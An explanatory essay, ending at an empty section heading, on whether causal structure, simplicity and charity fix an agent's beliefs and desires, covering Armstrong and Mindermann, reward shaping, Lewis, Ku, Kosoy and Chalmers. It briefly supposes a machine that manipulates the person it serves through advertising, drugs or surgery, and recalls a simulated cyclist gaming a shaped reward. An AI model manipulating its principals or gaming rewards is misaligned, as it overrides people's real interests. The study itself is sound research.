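Reports have to be interpreted too. If we connected a printer to register A, it would print "0.30". Someone defending the rival reading could reply that the agent's degree of belief is 0.46 and the printer doesn't convert it to the usual scale. With human speakers this sounds far-fetched, because "30 per cent" has a public meaning and people generally use it correctly. But we are then assuming that the speaker is sincere, understands the words and knows his own mind. That is a reasonable assumption about most people, but it goes beyond the facts about causes and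 effects inside the head.

Another test is calibration. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, the things it is 30 per cent confident of happen about 30 per cent of the time. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in the agent's town and the likelihoods in its updating circuit are accurate. The ordinary agent is then perfectly calibrated, and the rival overestimates the chance of rain. The rival also expects clouds on 58 per cent of mornings, while the ordinary agent expects them on 48 per cent.

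Calibration favours the ordinary reading in this town. But if we moved the agent to a town where it rained on 46 per cent of days, calibration would favour the rival reading, although nothing in the agent had changed. We also have to assume that the agent is well calibrated, and many people aren't. A surgeon may be too optimistic about his own operations, and if we chose whichever reading made his beliefs accurate, we could never discover that he was.

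The agent's history might give calibration more force. If a counter had set the rain entry to 0.3 after recording 30 wet days out of 100, we would naturally regard 0.3 as the agent's estimate of how often it rains. A defender of the rival could answer that the agent learns from the count but is biased towards rain. The circuits are compatible with this bias but don't require it.

### Whether the readings say the same thing

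Perhaps the two readings no more disagree than two thermometers, one marked in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. The philosopher Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), gives an example for which this is plausible. Multiply each of an agent's probabilities by 9 and add 1, so that the umbrella agent's degrees of belief become 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for dry. These numbers break the laws of probability. But if we also change the rule for choosing, so that we subtract each utility once after multiplying it by the degree of belief, the total for taking the umbrella is

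(3.7 × 6 − 6) + (7.3 × 4 − 4) = 16.2 + 25.2 = 41.4

This is 9 times 4.6. The total for leaving the umbrella is 50.4, or 9 times 5.6, so the agent makes the same choice. Zynda concludes that preferences alone don't show that an agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, proposes a test for when two such descriptions are notational variants. Any permitted beliefs must remain compatible with any permitted utilities. Each kind of number must also have a single conversion rule that applies to every value wherever it occurs. Zynda's transformation passes because "multiply by 9 and add 1" works for every degree of belief, just as one formula converts every Celsius temperature to Fahrenheit.

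The rescaling fails this test. A utility of 6 becomes 3 for rain but stays at 6 for a dry day, so no single rule converts utilities. The rescaling also doesn't always preserve which of two events the agent considers more likely. When the rain entry is 0.4, the ordinary agent thinks a dry day more likely than rain, while the rival is 57 per cent sure of rain. These are different opinions about the weather, so the draft is right to treat them as different psychologies.

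Philosophers whom the draft calls "constructivists" would disagree. They consider preferences fundamental, and probabilities and utilities only a way of summarising them. On this view, the ordinary reading and its rival describe the same preferences, and there is no further fact on which they differ. The question of what the umbrella agent really believes would then have no answer beyond a list of what it would choose.

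This is easier to accept for the umbrella agent than for Mr Smith. His wife wants to know whether a surgeon thinks her chance of survival is one-half or two-thirds, and she may decide whether to have the operation based on the answer. If constructivists are right, the surgeon has no such opinion for her to discover, only preferences that fit both answers.

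## Trading desires against planning

We have assumed that Mr Smith bets sensibly given what he believes and wants, whether he puts his wife's chances at one-half or two-thirds. If he may also plan badly, many more accounts of him fit his bets. For example, he could be almost certain that the operation will succeed but too timid to bet accordingly.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function we give it. The umbrella agent's behaviour is therefore compatible with any desires, including a desire to get soaked every day.

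The proof assumes we already know the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two milder problems. Doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change what the agent prefers. And if two reward functions lead a rational agent to behave alike in one environment, we can often tell them apart by watching it in others. But if the agent may be irrational, new environments needn't help, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the behaviour we observe.

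### Three degenerate pairs

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They then define three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. Suppose the umbrella agent's policy is to take the umbrella after dark clouds and otherwise leave it:

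| Pair | What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every reward is 0 | It follows the policy whatever it wants |
| Greedy: (p_g, R_π) | To follow the policy, which earns 1 point each time, while anything else earns 0 | It picks the action with the most points |
| Anti-greedy: (−p_g, −R_π) | Not to follow the policy, which costs 1 point each time, while anything else costs 0 | It picks the action with the fewest points |

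To see why these pairs are simple, write K(x) for the length of the shortest program for x. A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If this instruction has length a, then K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a. We can also turn a program for the policy into a program for a degenerate pair by adding a short instruction, of length b. For the greedy pair, it says to give 1 point for whatever the policy recommends. Putting these together,

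K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

So no pair that fits the policy can be more than a + b shorter than a degenerate one. The lengths a and b depend on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that a single symbol stands for the pair we consider correct. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which the added instructions are short.

This argument doesn't show that the intended pair, which people would judge reasonable, is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that separately, as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account of a person has to include how strong the person's biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would have to include the strength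 of the effect in each case. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so the pair would have to contain information about whoever was judging the person too.

Taking a program's running time into account doesn't help either. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner has to run the policy once for each action to find which one earns the point. But a planner that can read the reward function's program could run the policy only once. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest would meet this requirement.

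### Reversing the sign of every desire

A policy shows only what a planner does with one reward function, the agent's own. With access to the agent's circuits, we can test the planner with other reward functions. If an engineer changes the 8 in register B to 4, the total for leaving the umbrella falls from 5.6 to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and the agent now takes the umbrella. An indifferent planner would have left it at home whatever the agent's desires were. So if B holds the agent's desires, the agent's planner isn't indifferent.

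The same test can't exclude another of Armstrong and Mindermann's rivals. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). If (p, R) fits a policy, then (−p, −R) fits it too, and its description is only slightly longer or shorter. For the umbrella agent, we reverse the sign of every entry in B and read the comparator as a minimiser:

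| | Ordinary reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of taking the umbrella: rain, dry | 6, 4 | −6, −4 |
| Utility of leaving it: rain, dry | 0, 8 | 0, −8 |
| The comparator picks | The larger total | The smaller total |
| Totals at first: take, leave | 4.6, 5.6 | −4.6, −5.6 |
| Totals after dark clouds: take, leave | 5.125, 3.5 | −5.125, −3.5 |

On both readings, the agent leaves the umbrella at first and takes it after seeing clouds. But on the reversed reading, it most wants to be caught in the rain without the umbrella, and its planner always chooses the action with the worst expected outcome, given its desires.

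Since −p(−R) = p(R) for every R, the readings agree whatever an engineer writes into B. They also agree for every setting of A, because multiplying both totals by −1 always turns the larger into the smaller. The reversed reading therefore has full counterfactual support. It also satisfies component-wise decoding, since we find each desire by changing the sign of one entry in B, and each total by changing the sign of one total in the comparator. Even the strictest limits on translations would permit these sign changes.

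Most of the evidence against rescaled beliefs and desires also fails to distinguish the ordinary reading from the reversed one. A lever that changed the chance of rain would not help, because an action that raises expected utility on one reading lowers it on the other, and the planner picks it either way. A circuit that fired whenever the comparator's total rose would not help either, because it would be responding to good news on the ordinary reading and to bad news on the reversed one.

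An engineer might well describe B as a table of costs and the comparator as a device for finding the lowest expected cost. Saying that the agent wants low costs only restates the ordinary reading in different notation, and the agent still wants to stay dry. The reversed reading uses the same arithmetic but adds that the agent wants the outcomes it works to avoid.

A functionalist will object that this addition makes no sense, because Smith's account of desire would require the agent to be disposed to get wet, and it isn't. The circuits show what the agent is disposed to do, but the rule that desires must match those dispositions comes from the meaning of "desire".

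The rule also has exceptions, since smokers who want to quit often keep smoking. Lewis's method allows for them by requiring only most of the platitudes to be true. This excludes a planner that is perverse in everything, but not one that is perverse only in a limited area. For example, we could reverse only the rain entries in B and say that the comparator subtracts the products for rain instead of adding them. The agent would then plan well for dry days but badly for wet ones, and the total for taking the umbrella would still be 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × (−6) = 4.6.

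### Shrinking the modules to wires

Armstrong's redrawn diagram is an internal version of the indifferent planner, in which the belief and preference modules only pass information along. If the umbrella agent were redrawn this way, its action selector would contain both registers, the updating circuit, and the comparator.

If register B belongs to the action selector, the engineer's replacement of the 8 with a 4 changes how the agent plans but not what it desires, so it no longer counts against indifference. The greedy pair also has an internal version, in which the preference module makes up almost all of the agent and the action selector very little. For instance, the comparator might send a 1 down the line for the action it has picked and a 0 down the other. We could then say that the agent wants whatever has a 1 on its line, and that its planner is the wire from that line to its arm.

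Neither reading changes any component's values or rules, so no test of implementation can exclude either. Armstrong adds that simplicity tends to favour the conduit reading, because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins. One critic replied that boundaries take little to describe and often make the rest of the description much shorter. For example, when hockey teams switch ends for the second period, what happens next is much easier to describe if we have kept each team's goal separate from its way of playing.

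The critic's point works well for the umbrella agent, whose registers an engineer can rewrite one at a time. Armstrong answers that the division that gives the shortest description of a brain probably won't separate preferences from everything else. Nobody knows whether he is right, since we don't have a short description of a brain.

### Reward shaping

Some rivals keep the planner rational but change what the agent wants. Engineers who train AI systems by reward often add extra rewards to speed up learning, but this can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

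Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. We choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a then becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by γ for each step it has to wait. Suppose γ = 0.9, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(work) = 5. Going to work gains 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and returning home loses 5. The loss comes one step later, so the agent discounts it, and the round trip adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

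The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a long series of steps, each later potential is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The value of every plan that starts from the same place changes by the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the ranking unless we assume something about the environment.

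A commuter shows how much this can change a person's apparent desires:

| Transition | Ordinary reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to work | −1 | +4.5 | 3.5 |
| Stay at work | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Return home | 4 | −5 | −1 |

On the ordinary reading, she dislikes going to work and enjoys coming home. The shaped reading swaps these attitudes. On both readings, her best plan is to travel back and forth, because each trip makes the other possible.

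*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the match extends to some imperfect agents. If the commuter sometimes chooses badly, but less often when more is at stake, both readings can predict the same mistakes with the same frequency.

Whether her brain rules out the shaped reading depends on how it stores rewards. If each transition has its own register, the reading passes component-wise decoding, because we can add 4.5 to one register, subtract 5 from another, and so on, without looking at the rest. But suppose all transitions share one register, which holds the latest reward. It contains −1 both when she goes to work and when she stays there. On the shaped reading, that −1 stands for 3.5 when she goes and −1.5 when she stays, so we can't decode the register without also knowing where she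 was.

A brain could also store one number for each action, regardless of where the action leads. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey attempts to infer rewards from choices. They report that choices in one environment determine rewards only up to shaping, but that choices in two sufficiently different environments determine them up to a constant, if the agent is rational. Suppose the road to work is closed and everyone who sets out has to turn back. If setting out is worth −1, the commuter stays at home, but if it is worth 3.5 whether or not she arrives, she sets out every morning. If the brain instead has a register for each transition, the bonus depends on arriving, so the two readings agree again.

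Storing one number for each place is more restrictive still. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition on the environment under which behaviour determines such rewards up to a constant, and the commuter's world meets it. Shaping has to add 4.5 if she leaves home and 0 if she stays, but a single number for being at home can't vary with what she does there.

### Desires or expectations

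In an agent that learns, we can move the extra reward into the planner. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives only the ordinary rewards, but adds the potential to its initial estimates of how good each state will be. Wiewiora proves that they make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of policies, behave identically.

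This affects the proposal to calculate the brain's rewards by subtracting changes in expected value from the dopamine error signal. Suppose a new commuter has an expected value of 0 at home, and her first trip to work produces an error of 3.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the trip was 3.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −1 if her expected value on arrival is 5, and 3.5 if it is 0. An experimenter who measured every signal exactly would still have to decide which level of activity at work represents an expected value of 0. Shifting that level separately for each place changes the calculated rewards by exactly the amount that shaping adds.

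A shared scale for expectations would help fix desires. If the same neural activity had to represent the same expected value at home and at work, we could shift the scale's zero only by shifting it in both places together, which would add the same constant to every reward. Whether brains use a shared scale is an empirical question, though interpreting it as a scale of expected value already assigns it a role.

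### Whether simplicity is enough after all

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't shown Occam's razor to be insufficient. Their degenerate pairs all contain the policy, and perhaps the shortest way to describe a person's policy is to write down the intended planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. A degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair plus a few extra symbols, so a search for the shortest description would find the intended pair first.

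Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is true, only that their arguments leave it open. They need to show that the intended pair is more complex than the shortest description of the policy, not just that it is very complex. The fact that nobody has found a simple account of human rationality doesn't show that none exists, since physicists haven't finished their work either.

He also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as we explain a policy by applying a planner to a reward function. We could instead say that the initial conditions were empty and that the laws list everything that happens. This degenerate theory is hardly longer than the best one, yet few people conclude that we can't use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics.

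Armstrong replied that the intended pair contains more information than the policy, because it also determines which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. A program that yields both the policy and a complicated list of biases should be longer than one that yields only the policy, unless there is a simple way to work out the biases from the policy. Nobody has found one, which he takes as evidence that there isn't one. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest way to generate the policy is to generate the intended pair first, the program doesn't have to be longer to yield the biases too.

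Kokotajlo seems right on this point, and the conjecture is still unproven. But Armstrong has a better argument: we can't use simplicity to distinguish the intended pair from the same pair with both signs reversed. Kokotajlo objects that we could add two cancelling minus signs to any theory, yet Occam's razor works well enough elsewhere. The version without the extra minus signs is presumably simpler.

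Two versions of physics whose extra signs cancel out make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which we choose. With preferences, the choice matters because someone who wants to help a person uses the reward function without the planner, and the signs no longer cancel. Whether they help or harm the person then depends on a difference of a few symbols, which might go the other way in a language built around minimising. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better.

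### Which rivals would change how we help

Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Doubling all of someone's rewards, for example, is harmless for almost any purpose that concerns only that person.

Shaping doesn't affect advice about what to do next, since a friend would tell the commuter the same thing on either reading, wherever she is. But an employer who wants to compensate her for the trip she dislikes has to know which one it is. We could ask her to compare the trip to work, taken by itself, with the trip home. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this kind, with a certain pattern of random error, determine the reward for every possible transition. But these comparisons, like Mr Smith's preferences about whether his wife lives, aren't choices she ever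 faces, since nobody at home can choose to travel home.

Other rivals are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that a bus is on time on half of all days, and that a passenger's average reward for taking it is 1. A punctual bus might be worth 2 to him and a late one 0, or a punctual bus might be worth −4 and a late one 6. If the bus becomes punctual nine days in ten, his average reward becomes 1.8 in the first case and −3 in the second. Skalse and colleagues show that, for this reason, a reward function learned in one environment may be almost useless in another. Knowing everything a brain would do removes this problem, because that knowledge includes what the passenger would do if the bus became more punctual.

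Accepting a degenerate pair can do harm. If the umbrella agent wants nothing, we can't help it. If it wants only to follow its own policy, we can help it do what it would have done anyway, but we can't correct its mistakes, because it makes none. If its desires are the reverse of what they seem, we should take its umbrella away when it rains. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if a helper can't exclude any reward function, then whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

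They also consider a machine that can change the person it is supposed to help, through manipulative advertising, drugs or brain surgery. Afterwards, the person eagerly pursues something easy to provide. On one reading, the person is still rational and has new desires in the new circumstances, so the machine has done well by satisfying them. On the other, the person's desires have not changed and the machine has taken over the planner. Both readings predict everything the person does before and after the change.

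Kokotajlo gives a more ordinary example of a man who says he cares about the poor, but gives little, gives it where people will notice, and chooses charities that achieve little. We can say that he wants the poor to be better off and add a separate excuse for each habit, or that he wants people to think he cares. Someone trying to help him would suggest better charities on the first account and help him with publicity on the second. The second account is much simpler, but Kokotajlo leaves open whether that is a good enough reason to believe it.

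## Adding charity and simplicity to causal structure

Most people would decide what Kokotajlo's donor wants by asking which account makes better sense of him. Several philosophers and AI researchers have developed theories based on this approach. They accept everything we can learn from a brain's causal structure, then use principles of charity or simplicity to choose among the accounts consistent with it. Charity means preferring accounts on which an agent is largely rational and correct.

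### Lewis's principles

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words. We start out knowing nothing about Karl's mind but everything about him as a physical system, including his history and the causal and counterfactual relations among his physical states. We therefore have everything the stricter definitions of implementation require. Lewis wants to know how far the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, not how anybody could discover them in practice. Chalmers explains that the philosopher Donald Davidson, who named the problem, had allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour.

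Lewis proposes six principles, four of which mainly concern language. The other two also apply to an agent that can't speak:

- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of the actions open to him, the one he performs should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest.
- **Charity:** Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, by our standards.

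A crude form of charity would give Karl our opinions, even if his evidence was different. Lewis prefers to require a shared inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs. The same method should lead from our evidence roughly to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence roughly to his. Similarly, one set of basic values should lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's desires given his.

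These principles come from common sense, like Lewis's platitudes about mental states, and something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it roughly conforms to the principles. They therefore restrict how a brain's parts can be labelled, which the causal constraints left open.

Rationalization rules out the reading of the umbrella agent that reverses the sign of every desire, because the agent would then always choose the action with the lowest expected utility. It also rules out a reading that reverses only the desires about rain, because the agent would then choose the worse action after seeing dark clouds. Before the agent sees any clouds, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 4 = 1 and leaving it has 5.6, so the agent is right to leave it. After dark clouds, taking it has an expected utility of −1.6 and leaving it has 3.5, yet the agent takes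 it.

The rescaled reading, on which the agent is more confident of rain and less bothered by it, passes this test. Like the ordinary reading, it describes an agent that follows Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

Charity can sometimes favour one of these readings over the other. One agent's rain entry came from counting 30 wet days out of 100. On the rescaled reading, its odds on rain are 6 to 7, as though it had counted every wet day twice. If we treated our own evidence that way, our beliefs would be different. So Lewis's principle favours the ordinary reading, and a defender of the rescaled reading can't simply attribute a bias towards rain to the agent.

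But if the manufacturer chose 0.3 without any weather records, an inductive method has no evidence to work on, and we have to ask what we would have believed in the agent's place. Someone who knew nothing about the local weather might say 50 per cent. A rescaling factor of 7/3 gives the agent that belief, along with a utility of about 2.6 for having the umbrella in the rain. Charity about belief therefore seems to favour neither of our two readings here.

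Charity about desires can also conflict with charity about beliefs. Interpreters might mind getting wet so little that, for them, an umbrella's benefit in the rain is three-quarters of the nuisance of carrying it on a dry day. No reading then gives the agent both the interpreters' tastes and their way of forming beliefs. The ordinary reading gives it only their way of forming beliefs, and the rescaled reading gives it only their tastes.

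Lewis calls such cases the "indeterminacy of compromise" and finds it hard to deny that they occur. One of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He also notes that upbringing can change people's basic values, so that some learn to like raw eel. We might therefore let tastes differ more freely than methods of reasoning, and this would favour the ordinary reading. That seems sensible, but we would also have to judge how much weight to give each kind of charity.

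### Whether two interpretations can be equally good

Lewis does not accept that two different solutions could both fit every principle perfectly. Anyone who proved that they could, he writes, would "have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

Lewis calls this a credo and doesn't argue for it. It gives us a reason to look for another principle whenever two readings tie, but no reason to expect to find one. We can't just invent a principle to exclude a rival we dislike, because by Lewis's own standard a new principle has to be a platitude of common sense. A theory that introduced specialist scientific findings would change the subject. "Outcomes have the same utility in every state" would separate some rescaled pairs, but it isn't a platitude, and it is false of many people who buy insurance.

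Lewis (1983) says in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. We can then attribute to him only what all the schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns to him.

If only our two readings are tied, the cautious option leaves quite a lot true of the umbrella agent. The agent initially thinks a dry day more likely than rain, treats dark clouds as evidence of rain, and would rather have its umbrella if it rains. If every rescaling is tied, we lose the first of these claims, since some scaling factors make the agent almost certain of rain. On the daring option, the agent is both 30 and 46 per cent confident of rain, which is hard to understand as a description of one opinion.

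The philosopher Daniel Dennett was less worried by ties but thought they would almost never happen. In his "intentional stance", we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He compares interpretation to breaking a code. *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013) reproduces a passage in which he gives the cryptographer's maxim that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only one, though he adds that special circumstances can permit two.

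The maxim works for codes because a wrong key is very unlikely to turn a long message into sensible English by chance. The longer the message, the less likely this is, and a human life is like a very long message. But the rescaled reading doesn't fit by chance. We calculated it from the ordinary reading, and the same calculation works for an agent of any complexity. For an agent that distinguishes a million states of the world, we can choose a million factors instead of two, so complexity alone gives us more rival readings.

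Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes a different way for two interpretations to be equally good. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each leaving some of the data as noise. Similarly, two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to a person, and even disagree about some of what the person will do, yet predict about equally well overall. Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then make one interpreter right.

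Dennett's tie between interpreters depends on both making mistakes. If we knew everything the person would do, we could at least list each interpreter's mistakes and decide which were worse. The rival interpretations of the umbrella agent fit all its choices, so there are no such mistakes to compare.

### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

The philosopher June Ku has tried to write principles like these as a computer program. Her project, MetaEthical.AI, uses a programming language based on set theory to define the goals an AI should have. It assumes unlimited computing power and complete causal models of the world and of the human brains in it, so Ku intends it as a precise definition that practical systems could approximate.

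Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) sets out how to find the "decision algorithm" that a brain implements. This is an abstract agent with degrees of belief, preferences and rules for changing them and acting on them. The procedure, slightly simplified, is:

1. Describe the brain as a causal model, with variables and rules for how they affect one another.
2. Look for a decision algorithm and a function that maps brain states to the algorithm's states. We should get the same result whether we run the brain and then translate, or translate and then run the algorithm.
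3. Favour algorithms that compress the brain's causal transitions, meaning that they give a short description of how the brain changes.
4. Favour algorithms whose probabilities are coherent and whose decisions serve their preferences.
5. Favour ambitious algorithms, which explain as much of the brain as possible.

The second step is a causal constraint much like Chalmers's, which Ku cites as its inspiration. We have seen that with unrestricted translations, one can find almost any algorithm in a network, so the compression in the third step has to exclude contrived translations. Most of Ku's charity is in the fourth step, which concerns whether the agent is rational and doesn't require its beliefs to be true.

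Ku then assigns meanings to the algorithm's states. The simplest states are sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence. Other states get their meanings from logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of this and that sensory state". The umbrella agent's sensor signal would mean something like "this signal is occurring", and the rain entry would concern whatever makes the signal three times as likely. As before, that description fits rain in one town and volcanic ash in another.

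One reader of Ku's work doubted that we can find desires by looking only inside an agent. A thermostat with a metal strip that closes a switch might be trying to warm a room or to cool it, depending on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system refers to things outside it when attributing such contents to it better explains its reasoning. This answer works better for people, who constantly reason about hidden causes, than for thermostats.

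Ku's criteria exclude several rival interpretations of the umbrella agent. The fourth step rules out reversed desires. The fifth counts against shrinking the planner to a wire, because the algorithm would then explain only the wire and leave the rest of the agent's workings unexplained as part of its "preferences".

The rescaled reading is coherent and rational and explains just as much of the agent, so only compression could rule it out. In the original agent, compression slightly favours the ordinary reading, which uses the numbers in register A unchanged, while the rescaled reading has to convert them. But this advantage depends on how the engineer happened to build the agent.

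Suppose another engineer builds a version in which register A holds weights of 3 for rain and 7 for dry, with no step to make them sum to 1. An amplifier doubles the rain signal on its way to the comparator, and register B holds 3 for having the umbrella in the rain. The other entries in B are unchanged. The totals are now

- Take: 2 × 3 × 3 + 7 × 4 = 46
- Leave: 2 × 3 × 0 + 7 × 8 = 56

These are ten times the original totals, and the new agent always makes the same choices as the old one. But we can count the amplifier as part of the desires or as part of the beliefs:

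| The amplifier belongs to | Belief in rain at first | Utility of having the umbrella in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| The desires | 3 to 7, or 30% | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The beliefs | 6 to 7, or 46% | 3 |

The two readings use the same parts and the same numbers, and their descriptions of the circuit are equally long. They differ only in whether we group the product as 3 × (2 × 3) or as (3 × 2) × 3. We can't use simplicity or rationality to choose between them. We would need charity about truth, or some other principle, to decide which factors belong to the beliefs and which to the desires.

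### Kosoy's measure of agency

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy approaches the problem through infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't settle on a single probability distribution. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that such an agent keeps a set of distributions and chooses the action whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, use this theory to say which programs the universe is running. A hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, including outputs they don't actually give. Roughly, a program is running if the world would have looked different had its output been different. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if a program's output were 1, and 0.2 if its output were 0. Their method then gives a probability of at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7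 that the program is running.

Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, almost every program would count as running all the time, because the output of a calculation such as 2 + 2 is never in doubt. Infra-Bayesian uncertainty about outputs avoids this form of triviality. But the method gives only a lower limit on which programs are running. We can never conclude that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world might reveal it.

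Kosoy and Appel also measure how good a program is at pursuing a given goal. They pick policies at random and ask how likely it is that one would do at least as well:

g = −log Pr(a random policy does at least as well)

To find out what an agent wants, we could look for a goal that it pursues well. With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 10 bits on a goal if only one random policy in 1,024 could do as well. But almost anything would score well on the goal of behaving exactly as it does, so Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, subtracts a penalty for the complexity of the goal and of the agent's prior beliefs.

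With this penalty, the degenerate accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be about as simple as any score poorly. Suppose the shortest program for a policy is 100 bits long, and we pick policies at random with a bias towards simple ones, so that the chance of picking this one is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The greedy account, on which the agent wants only to follow its own policy, scores about 100 bits for success, but describing that desire also takes about 100 bits, so its net score is close to 0. If the agent wants nothing, every policy does equally well, so its success is 0. If its desires are the reverse of what they seem, nearly every policy does better, so its success is close to 0. An ordinary goal that took 20 bits to describe, and that only one random policy in 2⁶⁰ could pursue as well, would score 60 − 20 = 40 bits, more than any of these.

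The result depends on how we pick the random policies. If every sequence of actions were equally likely, a policy that made 1,000 two-way choices would have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The greedy account would then score about 1,000 − 100 = 900 bits and win easily.

Kosoy's measure doesn't help much with the rescaled reading. Rescaling divides every policy's expected utility by the same number, so the same random policies do at least as well on both readings, and the success scores are equal. Only the penalty can differ, by however many more or fewer bits it takes to write 0.46 and 3 instead of 0.3 and 6.

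Kosoy begins her discussion of how to infer an agent's utility function by assuming that we already know its prior. This prevents a change in the beliefs we attribute to the agent from being offset by a change in the desires we attribute to it. Even then, it is hard to prove that the utility function is unique. She conjectured that two utility functions that share an ideal policy must be equivalent in a certain local sense, but a later note marks the conjecture as false in that form. Other versions might still be true.

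The original theory also restricted what an agent could want. Under its "monotonicity principle", an agent could never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so the destruction of the universe was always the worst possible outcome. A reader pointed out that people can easily imagine worse, and Kosoy had no settled answer. A later paper, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the restriction with new definitions. The original principle would have misdescribed anyone who thought some lives worse than no life at all, which is a reason to be wary of formal principles of interpretation.

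### Chalmers on information and use

Chalmers's programme for AI systems has the same form as Lewis's problem, but starts from computational facts instead of physical ones. He proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgements, with a degree of confidence for each judgement. He argues that we could determine a system's attitudes if we had a complete theory of content and full knowledge of the system's algorithm and surroundings, but adds that it isn't obvious whether such a theory is possible.

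Chalmers expects one principle to hold even for an AI whose psychology was very unlike ours. The principle is that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He expects it to hold because he thinks it is probably part of what it is to believe and desire. Like Lewis's Rationalization, the principle excludes reversed desires but allows both the ordinary reading and the rescaled one.

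Chalmers would add information, meaning what a state correlates with under the relevant conditions. For the umbrella agent, we would write the thought log entry that matches how often it rains. Under calibration, the agent's beliefs awkwardly seemed to change when we moved it to a wetter town. On some theories Chalmers describes, the relevant conditions are those in which the system evolved or learned, so an agent that learned in the drier town would keep its 30 per cent belief after the move.

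This is an improvement, but it may not be enough for evolved creatures. Natural selection acts on animals' behaviour, which depends on their beliefs and desires together. A mouse that overestimates the danger from owls and fears them mildly will run for cover as often as one that judges the danger correctly and fears them more. Selection favours both equally, so we can't assume that it made the mouse's beliefs accurate and that its desires account for the rest of its behaviour.

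Chalmers doesn't expect our everyday categories to be final. He suggests that researchers may need to design more precise replacements for "belief" and "desire", and that several notions may deserve each name. Different definitions might then give different answers about the umbrella agent without any real disagreement. Someone who wanted to help the agent would still have to decide which notion of desire to act on.

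### People who really are irrational

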